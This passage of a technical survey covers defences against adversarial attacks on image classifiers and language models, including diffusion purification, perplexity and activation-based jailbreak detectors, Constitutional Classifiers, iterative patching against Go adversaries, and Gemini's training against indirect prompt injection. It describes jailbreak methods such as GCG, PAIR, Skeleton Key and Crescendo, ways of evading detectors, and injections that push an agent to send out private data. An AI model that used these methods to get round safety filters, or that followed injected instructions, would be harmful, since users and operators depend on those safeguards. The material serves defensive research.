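Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label with high confidence everywhere within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this behaviour has no sensible continuation outside the budget. They instead train the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, and reject images on which its confidence is low. For an image altered by δ, the target probabilities are

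λ · (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^10

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 1 on the original image, 0.41 after a tenth of the allowed change and 0.10 after half of it, which is a pure guess. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images. The attacks on the other half maximise confidence in a wrong class, because a low-confidence mistake would be rejected.

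Stutz and colleagues let every network reject images, and set each threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. They then ran up to seven kinds of attack with many restarts and counted the most damaging result for each image. The table gives the resulting error in per cent, where lower is better. "AT" is adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, "CCAT" is the confidence-calibrated version, and L1 is the sum of the changes to all pixel values.

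| Attack | CIFAR-10: AT | CIFAR-10: CCAT | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | SVHN: AT | SVHN: CCAT | SVHN: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7 | 68.4 | 94.1 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 73.0 |
| L∞, 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 79.5 |
| L2, 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 | 90.6 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 78.1 |
| L1, 24 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 67.5 |
| L0, 10 pixels | 74.4 | 23.0 | 49.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 41.5 |
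| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 78.7 | 66.1 | 70.0 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 9.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the new training gave no advantage against the attack used in training, or against a larger version of it. It helped a lot against L2, L1 and L0 attacks, which neither network had been trained on. Since the ordinary adversarially trained network could also reject inputs, the difference must come from the training targets. Mahalanobis distance did badly even though none of the attacks targeted its score.

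The system rejects few clean images. On CIFAR-10, its error on clean images was 10.1% without rejection and 6.7% among the accepted images. These figures imply that it rejects about 4.6% of clean images, and that it would have misclassified about four in five of those. Even without rejection, its clean error was lower than the adversarially trained network's 16.6%. Raising the limit on rejections to 5% of correctly classified images reduced the errors under attack only slightly.

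The robustness figures may be optimistic. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, while all the runs together produced 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to attack, but it also means that the search often missed attacks that existed, so a better search might find more. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) adds that the training controls confidence in the true class, whereas the rejection rule uses the highest confidence in any class. The two can differ when the network misclassifies an image.

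The L2 result on CIFAR-10 is at least plausible under Tramèr's theorem. It implies a classifier with about 43% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1, half the budget, and existing classifiers had already reached 36% at the larger distance of 1.35. Stutz and colleagues designed and ran all the attacks in the table themselves.

### Detectors with certificates

A certificate is a proof that, for a given image, the system either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget, so no better attack within that budget can succeed on that image. One way to get a certificate is to calculate the range of values that each unit in the network can take when the pixels vary by up to ε, and carry these ranges through to the output.

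Giving the network an option to reject inputs makes robustness easier to prove. Suppose that, within the perturbation budget, the true class's score could fall to 1 and a wrong class's score could rise to 2. The classifier alone then can't be certified on this image. If the network also has a "reject" output whose score never falls below 2.2 within the budget, the wrong class can never have the highest score. The true class must still score higher than "reject" on the original image, or the system would reject the image even without an attack.

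Sheikholeslami, Rezaabad and Kolter published a provably robust classifier with detection in 2021, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) uses several detection classes instead of one. The certified results that Tramèr compared suggest that rejection can let a classifier tolerate perturbations roughly twice as large at the same accuracy. But the detector's certified accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is only half of what the best adversarially trained classifier now achieves under the strongest known attacks.

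### Purifying an image with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which purifies images as PixelDefend did, but with a diffusion model trained only on ordinary images. It works in three steps:

1. Shrink the image x′ slightly and add random noise z, giving √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise. Each small step follows the gradient of the log density, towards more probable images, and adds a little fresh noise.
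3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

With a common noise schedule, 100 of the 1,000 noising steps multiply each pixel value by 0.95 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. An attack of 8/255 changes a pixel by at most 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is about five times larger. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also prove a bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, which grows with the noise. As expected, *DiffAttack* (2023) found in experiments that more noise steadily lowered clean accuracy, while a moderate amount gave the best robust accuracy.

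The first theorem does not imply that the attack disappears. An attack coordinates its changes across pixels, while random noise largely cancels out. For a unit whose weights on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image differ only in sign, the attack still adds up to about 180, compared with a standard deviation of 18 for the noise. The denoising therefore has to remove much of the attack.

Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.4 percentage points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 points higher on ImageNet. The advantage reached 36 points against types of attack that were not used in the adversarial training. If these results had held, a density model trained without any attacks would have provided more robustness than adversarial training.

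### Later tests of DiffPure

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient through the whole denoising process, which calls a large network many times. Storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors build up.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead calculated gradients through a version of the process with fewer denoising steps and averaged them over several random runs. They also found that PGD was a stronger attack here than AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.6%. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, later computed the exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results as needed, and corrected several errors in earlier code that had attempted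 this.

The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers and the samples of test images differ somewhat between the two papers.

| Gradients used by the attacker | Rule for scoring | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | One purification | 74.4% | Lee and Kim |
| Shortened denoising | One purification | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| Exact | One purification | 48.1% | Kassis and colleagues |
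| Exact | Majority vote of ten | 39.5% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Exact | All ten must be right | 17.2% | Kassis and colleagues |

The scoring rule matters because purification is random. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the same image. If each purification of an attacked image has a 10% chance of ending in a wrong label, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%. The 17.2% is the right figure for a login system that allows ten tries, and the majority vote is a sensible defense for such a system. An adversarially trained classifier is usually deterministic, so resubmission does not help the attacker.

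Even the single-purification results are below the 59.5% scored by the best 2019 model on RobustBench. Other purifiers did worse. A guided variant of the method fell from 75.6% to 24.1% in Lee and Kim's tests. MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but the original attack had failed to calculate gradients through the guidance. With the correct gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% under a majority vote.

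They explain these failures with a theorem. The attack's gradient passes through the diffusion model, so the attacker can steer the model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. This is a good reason not to assume that purified images must be ordinary. The theorem does not establish how far an attacker can steer the model within a given budget, so the evidence for the size of the problem is experimental.

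Kassis and colleagues also designed a low-frequency attack, which changes neighbouring pixels together and limits the change by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a fixed limit per pixel. When DiffPure classified images by majority vote, this attack reduced its robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. *DiffBreak* therefore undermines the main argument for purification, that it protects against unseen attacks. Purification did better against StAdv, an older attack that shifts pixels. StAdv could not defeat the majority vote without visibly damaging the image.

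Adding an adversarially trained classifier did not help against the low-frequency attack, which left the combination at 0.8%. Neither part had trained on changes of this kind. A different group confirmed the basic result in *TARO* (2026), where a version of DiffPure fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. The paper reports that its own purifier held up substantially better, but that evidence comes from tests by the purifier's designers.

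### Density, randomness and training on attacks

DiffPure's classifier and diffusion model are trained without attacked images, so its robustness must come from the model of ordinary images or from the added randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tried to separate these two sources by giving the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use. Under this test, the purifiers showed little ability to remove the attack. The paper concludes that they had relied mainly on randomness to keep the attacker from finding an effective direction. It proposes training the diffusion model on attacked images too, and reports improvements across several datasets and attacks.

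Purifiers are also hard to test in newer uses. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied exact-gradient attacks to purifiers that protect AI agents reading images on web-shop pages. On a sample of 20 pages, running the attack for longer and adding a restart lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another. With a budget of 128/255, enough to turn any image almost uniformly grey, accuracy was still 30% and 35% on ten pages. Some of those correct decisions may be luck, but the attack probably still failed to find changes that would have worked.

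## Detectors for language models: improbable text, internal activity and trained filters

Filters that reject improbable text catch machine-generated gibberish but miss attacks written in fluent prose. Detectors that measure a model's internal activity can catch some fluent attacks, though their accuracy varies greatly between kinds of attack. Filters trained on examples of forbidden and permitted requests have the strongest published results, but they cover only the subjects their designers chose.

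### Perplexity

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one score. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the standard formula, as given in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If every token has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is the number of bits per token, so a perplexity filter applies the same kind of test to text that Song and colleagues' PixelCNN detector applied to images.

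Interest in these filters grew in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published GCG, an automated search that adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request to make a model comply. The strings are usually gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two filters against GCG on five small open models. One filter scored the whole prompt, and the other scored each stretch of ten tokens separately. Each let through at most 1% of the attacks.

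Scoring a prompt in short stretches helps because ordinary text can hide a little gibberish in the overall score. Suppose 100 tokens with a perplexity of 20 are followed by 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only 38, but if it is split into ten-token stretches, the last two each score 1,000.

False alarms were a serious problem. The whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token filter 8.9%. An example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows how easily a typo can cause a false alarm. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, but misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

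Jain and colleagues also tried an attack that aimed for both low perplexity and a harmful answer. The search had trouble achieving both, and the best version passed the ten-token filter only about a third of the time. Most image detectors do much worse against adaptive attacks, likely because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole tokens. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image, and warned that better search methods might change the result.

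People and other language models can write fluent prompts directly, so attackers didn't need better search methods. Alon and Kamfonas also proposed perplexity filtering in 2023, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that the method's designers had acknowledged that it fails on prompts people write by hand. In the 2026 paper's test of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks, a perplexity filter flagged none at any of five thresholds, and the jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them.

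*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) compares how well a perplexity filter removes gibberish and readable attacks. When the filter removed the highest-scoring 20% of prompts instead of 10%, the number of remaining GCG prompts, which are mostly gibberish, fell from 424 to 213. For AutoDAN, which searches for readable prompts, the number fell from 1,040 to 1,038. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a harmful request can be as predictable as any other.

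### Distance and direction in a model's activity

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. A detector can score these vectors by distance, for example with the Mahalanobis distance from the vectors of ordinary prompts. It can also score them by direction. The defender averages the vectors h for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and takes the difference:

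r = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

The score for a new prompt is the cosine of the angle between its vector and r. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind controls refusal in each of 13 chat models.

The direction score and the distance score can disagree. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and harmless requests average (0, 1) while harmful ones average (2, 1), so their difference, r, is (2, 0). A prompt at (0, 6) is at right angles to r, just like the harmless average, so its direction score marks it as harmless. A distance score would flag it, unless ordinary prompts vary a lot in the second number.

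### Do jailbreaks share a region?

If all jailbreaks produced similar internal activity, a defender could use known jailbreaks to learn to recognise new ones. Two papers from 2026 give opposite impressions of whether the activity is similar.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, studied eight models, some with safety training and some without, including one with a different architecture from the rest. For each layer, they compressed the activity on each prompt into 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on these to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. This worked well in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards. They concluded that jailbreaks leave a stable signature in a model's activity.

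Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on seven families of attack, including role-play, coded text, translations and GCG. The attacks spread over several regions, and some overlapped with ordinary requests, including harmless questions that only sound dangerous. Dang and colleagues call the plots qualitative and say the plots cannot settle whether the families share a direction in the full activation space.

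The difference in method could explain much of the disagreement. A classifier is trained to find whatever separates the two groups, while the plots show how the data spread out overall. Suppose three attack families lie at (0, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 2), and ordinary requests lie at (2, 0). The second coordinate separates attacks from ordinary requests perfectly, but the first varies more, so a one-dimensional principal-component plot would keep only the first. The families would then appear at 0, 2 and 4, with ordinary requests on top of the middle one. The plots by Dang and colleagues have two or three dimensions, but they compress thousands of numbers and can hide a separation in the same way.

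Kadali and Papalexakis used mostly hand-written jailbreaks that assign the model a persona or tell it to ignore its rules, and they included no GCG attacks. Such prompts have much in common, so a classifier could be recognising role-play or a particular style of instruction. Kadali and Papalexakis also tried to disrupt jailbreaks by skipping the layers that showed the strongest signs of one. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 ordinary prompts unaffected, but the test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training ones. Neither experiment shows whether a classifier trained on some families of jailbreak would recognise another. The consistency across models is also limited, because each model had its own classifier.

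Results depend just as much on which ordinary prompts the attacks are compared with. Dang and colleagues measured how well attention entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, separated harmful requests from two sets of harmless ones. The AUROC was close to 1 in many layers when the harmless set was school mathematics problems, but near or below 0.5, no better than guessing, in many layers when it was general instructions. A detector tested only against mathematics problems may therefore have learned only to tell mathematics from other text.

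In another test, Dang and colleagues tracked how attention entropy changed as the model wrote its answer. A score that treated higher values as suspicious caught almost no attacks, because that assumption was wrong. When they used the data to decide whether high or low values were suspicious, the score caught an average of 77% of attacks at a false positive rate of 4.4%.

The two papers are compatible, because attack families can occupy different regions and still be separable from a given set of ordinary prompts. A stronger test would be to train a detector without examples of one family and check whether it can distinguish that family from ordinary prompts of similar length and subject.

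### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield, an earlier detector, compared the model's internal activity on a prompt with two learned directions, each at a single layer. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar designed an attack against it that succeeded 46% of the time on average, although the original paper had reported no successful attacks in some settings.

They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine between the model's activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. They fitted one Gaussian to these numbers for 100 ordinary prompts and another for 100 openly harmful ones. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two, so a high score means the prompt resembles neither kind. Openly harmful requests pass, presumably because the model should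 refuse them itself.

RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needed 30 from each attack family. RTV caught all 164 attacks made against JBShield when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary and openly harmful prompts, and 81% at a 1% false positive rate. The table compares the two detectors on standard attacks, with 50 prompts for each. PAIR uses one language model to write and revise prompts for another.

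| Attack | JBShield, detection accuracy | RTV, detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts collected online | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Five others, including Zulu translations | 97–100% | 100% |

These figures are better evidence about shared regions than the plots are. Without using any jailbreak examples, RTV clearly distinguished most jailbreak families from both ordinary and openly harmful requests. It did worst on PAIR and AutoDAN, which write fluent prompts. Derya and Sunar say that PAIR's prompts produce internal activity close to that produced by harmless ones.

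They also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. According to Derya and Sunar, making the model stop refusing changes the same measurements that the attacker has to keep normal. Image attackers can usually fool the classifier without changing the detector's score. RTV may be harder to evade because it measures something the attack needs to change.

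This result is promising, but it comes from the detector's designers and covers only one model, Llama-3-8B. They used a trial with 20 prompts to choose how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. The smallest of the five values they tried worked best, so an even smaller one might work better. Bailey and colleagues had earlier evaded Mahalanobis detectors that use a model's raw activity, with an attack that directly alters the model's internal representation of the input. Derya and Sunar did not test RTV against attackers with such access.

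### Filters trained on forbidden and permitted requests

A defender who knows which answers would be dangerous can train a filter to recognise them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that the AI company Anthropic developed for its Claude models. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The field here was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built the filters in four steps:

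1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. Use a language model to write requests and answers of each kind.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless text from other sources.
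4. Train one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate is too high.

This is supervised detection. The filter learns something close to the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) described earlier, but the defender generates the examples of q(x) instead of waiting for attackers to supply them. The examples define the forbidden region mainly by subject, so it can include a fluent request but should not include a misspelt film review. Defenders can update the constitution when a new threat appears, but there is no reason to expect the filter to work on a dangerous subject that the constitution leaves out.

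Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, and about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one. None of the 113 reports from participants described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical.

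The later version blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack absent from its training data. Without the filters, the model blocked 14%. The filters caused about 19 more refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the paid testers had attacked only the prototype, so the study did not show that one system could both resist determined attackers and refuse few ordinary requests.

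Automated tests can overstate protection because real attackers can try again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested this with simpler defences on two small models. The best defence adds safety instructions to every prompt and has the model review its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, single attempts from a fixed set of attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time with this defence and 34% without it. When the attacker could make ten attempts, the success rate was 45% with the defence and 74% without it. Most of the increase came from repetition, since an attacker who never saw the defended model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled harmful tasks. These figures do not apply to Anthropic's filters, but they are a reason not to treat a 95% block rate as the chance of stopping a persistent attacker.

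### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with the prompt that led to it. They then reduced the cost by screening everything with a cheaper detector and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final version, the cheap detector is a linear probe, which computes

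p(harmful) = σ(wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the protected model's own activity at the current token, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has already computed ψ to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

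On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier testers, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes. The theorem about filters with much less computing power than the model does not appear to cover probes, because a probe can use the results of the large model's computation.

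The table compares four systems. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious failures | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
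| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first system added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the last would add less than 1%.

The improvement in protection is less certain because serious failures were so rare. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 failures. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. No tester in the 1,736 hours spent on the final system got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, and neither did any paid tester on the two-classifier system. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, with substantial effort and automated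 tools, so the result depends partly on who does the testing.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison, since they measured it for their own version of the older design. On that basis, refusals fell by about a third.

A first stage that uses little compute can miss attacks, which then never reach the second stage. Bayoumi and colleagues originally used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection, but removed it because it passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for the probe, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or roughly 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses.

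A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges, while the whole-prompt perplexity filter would flag about 63,000 ordinary prompts in a million. If ten of the million exchanges were real attacks and the system caught them all, 2% of the 500 refusals would be correct. The false refusals probably fall unevenly on users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

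## Experiments on patching known attacks in Go programs and language models

A patch usually stops the attack that prompted it, sometimes after a single example. In most of these experiments, an attacker who then searched for weaknesses in the patched system found another successful attack. The best published results come from language models trained on strong, optimised attacks, but determined attackers still succeed against those models 2% to 13% of the time.

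### The patching cycle

Most of the work follows five steps:

1. Find an attack that succeeds, through automated search, paid testers or records of use.
2. Generate variants of it, for example by asking a language model to apply the same technique to other requests.
3. Retrain the model, or a filter in front of it, on these variants with the correct outputs. Mix in ordinary examples so that it keeps its other abilities.
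4. Check for harm to ordinary use, such as an increase in harmless requests that the system refuses.
5. Test the system on variants held out from training.

The last step measures how well the patch generalizes beyond its examples, but not how hard the next attack will be to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally easy-to-find weaknesses and a patch closes one of them. The old attack's success rate falls to zero, but a new search takes almost exactly as long as before. Testing whether the patch made attacks harder in general requires a new search against the patched system.

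### Go programs

Go looks like a favourable case for patching. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is already adversarial, so making a program more robust need not weaken its play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a reliable way to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. An adversary trained only to beat KataGo leads it to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack is poor Go, and amateurs can beat the adversary that uses it. People can also learn to carry out the attack without a computer.

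In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to patch the vulnerability by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued training the original adversary against the patched program. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one. A different adversary, started from an earlier stage of training, found a weakness unrelated to rings.

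They also tried patching KataGo repeatedly. In each of nine rounds, they trained it against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were against itself. After each round, KataGo won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained against, when it had enough time to search.

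The table shows how often attackers won. "Visits" are the search steps KataGo takes before each move, and more visits make it stronger. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

| Program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the patch | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic adversary, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
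| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic adversary, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic adversary, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The May 2024 program had already trained on positions from both attacks that beat the December version, but it still lost to another cyclic attack, which used a larger, more elongated ring. These rings look much alike to human players, who can easily defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes without learning the general idea.

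The patches made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary never won more than 4% of games at 4,096 visits, even after 1,401 GPU-days of computation, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to win at high visits. Defending against one fixed attack also took relatively little computation. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The last adversary still used only 26% as much computation as the defended program, presumably because the program's total includes its original training.

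Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and that the main obstacle is the resources needed to find them. Changing the type of neural network did not help. A cyclic adversary beat the vision transformer program they trained in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar outcome for a neural network that corrects errors in a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut the number of successful attacks on the network's main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then succeeded mostly by exploiting a different weak point.

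### Patching a filter after one example

Language models have far more possible inputs than Go, but defenders can use other language models to generate variants of an attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a defender gets from seeing only a few successful jailbreaks.

They used six published strategies:

- having another language model rewrite a prompt until it works (PAIR)
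- hiding the request inside a writing or coding task (ReNeLLM)
- asking the model to change its own rules (Skeleton Key)
- filling the prompt with examples of a model complying (many-shot jailbreaking)
- approaching the request gradually over several turns (Crescendo)
- writing the request in code (Cipher)

Each strategy also had a variant that the defender never saw. With Cipher, for example, the defender saw messages in a Caesar cipher or number codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. The harmful requests in the training and test sets did not overlap.

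The defended systems were GPT-4o and two small open models, each with Llama Guard 2 filtering incoming prompts. For each attack strategy, the defender saw between one and 25 successful attacks. A language model then tried 1,000 times to write similar attacks with other harmful requests. Some attempts were garbled or nearly harmless, but the defences used them anyway.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material:

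| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Retrains Llama Guard 2 on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Best on both the same strategies and unseen variants |
| Text patterns | Has a language model write search patterns that match the attacks | More than 15-fold reduction on the same strategies, much weaker on variants |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Much weaker on variants |
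| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks | Smaller reduction, but holds up better on variants |
| Defensive text | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the prompt | Sometimes better on variants than on the same strategies |

Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned filter reduced the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by 99.6% (more than 240-fold), and that of the unseen variants by 93.6% (more than 15-fold), averaged over the three systems.

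The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on repeated copies of the single observed example, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets. Training it on variants from 1,000 generation attempts per strategy lowered that rate to about 1.3%. The variants helped the text patterns and the embedding classifier less, reducing attack success rates by about half.

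All five methods refused more harmless requests than the original system did. The fine-tuned filter added the fewest refusals, partly because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. This result may somewhat understate how often the filter would refuse other harmless requests, because the test prompts and the harmless training prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's creators had also removed inappropriate content, which probably took out many of the borderline questions that filters tend to refuse wrongly.

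The fine-tuned filter is a patch because it targets particular attacks and leaves the protected model unchanged. It is also a detector of a known attack region, because training on attacks and harmless prompts teaches it roughly the likelihood ratio described earlier. Training on generated variants of each observed attack widens that region, which probably helps the filter catch unseen versions of the same strategy. An attack in a different region could still get past it.

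The experiment did not test that case, because the defender had seen at least one example of every strategy. Peng and colleagues also generated the test attacks in advance, so nobody searched for prompts that would get past the retrained filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds might find ways to exploit it.

This approach also makes sense only if the operator notices a successful jailbreak and the harm done before the repair is tolerable. A patch can protect against someone who needs hundreds of answers over several weeks, but it comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster.

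### Fine-tuning Gemini against prompt injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google retrained Gemini 2.5 itself to resist attacks hidden in emails, documents and calendar entries. In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the model send private information, such as a passport number, to someone else.

Google built the training examples in three stages. It first created many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. It then used automated attacks to produce thousands of injections that worked, and inserted these into the conversations. Finally, it generated correct responses by adding an explicit warning to the prompt, and kept only those in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The training examples left out the warning, so Gemini had to learn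 to behave as if it were there. Google also used reinforcement learning on attacks.

The training appeared to work very well against old attacks. When 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0 were tested, they succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts involved tools left out of the training. Shi and colleagues then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives success rates in per cent. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

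| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Beam search, which adds nearly random text, stopped working almost entirely. TAP and actor-critic, which write readable text, did much better, and with the calendar tool TAP was nearly as successful as before. Shi and colleagues point out that they would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks.

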